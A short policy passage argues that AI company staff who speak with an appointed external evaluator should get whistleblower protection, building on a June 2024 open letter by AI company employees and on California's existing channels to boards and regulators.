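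In a June 2024 open letter, reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, employees of AI companies argued that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. California has since provided versions of the channels to the board and regulators.

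Legislators could add the third fairly easily by protecting what staff tell an evaluator appointed by the company or a regulator, within the agreed subject of the evaluation. A developer could no longer dismiss the evaluator's contact at the company for answering questions fully, though it could still dismiss someone who sent model designs to a friend. Evaluators would be more likely to hear about problems such as a monitor that someone had switched off.
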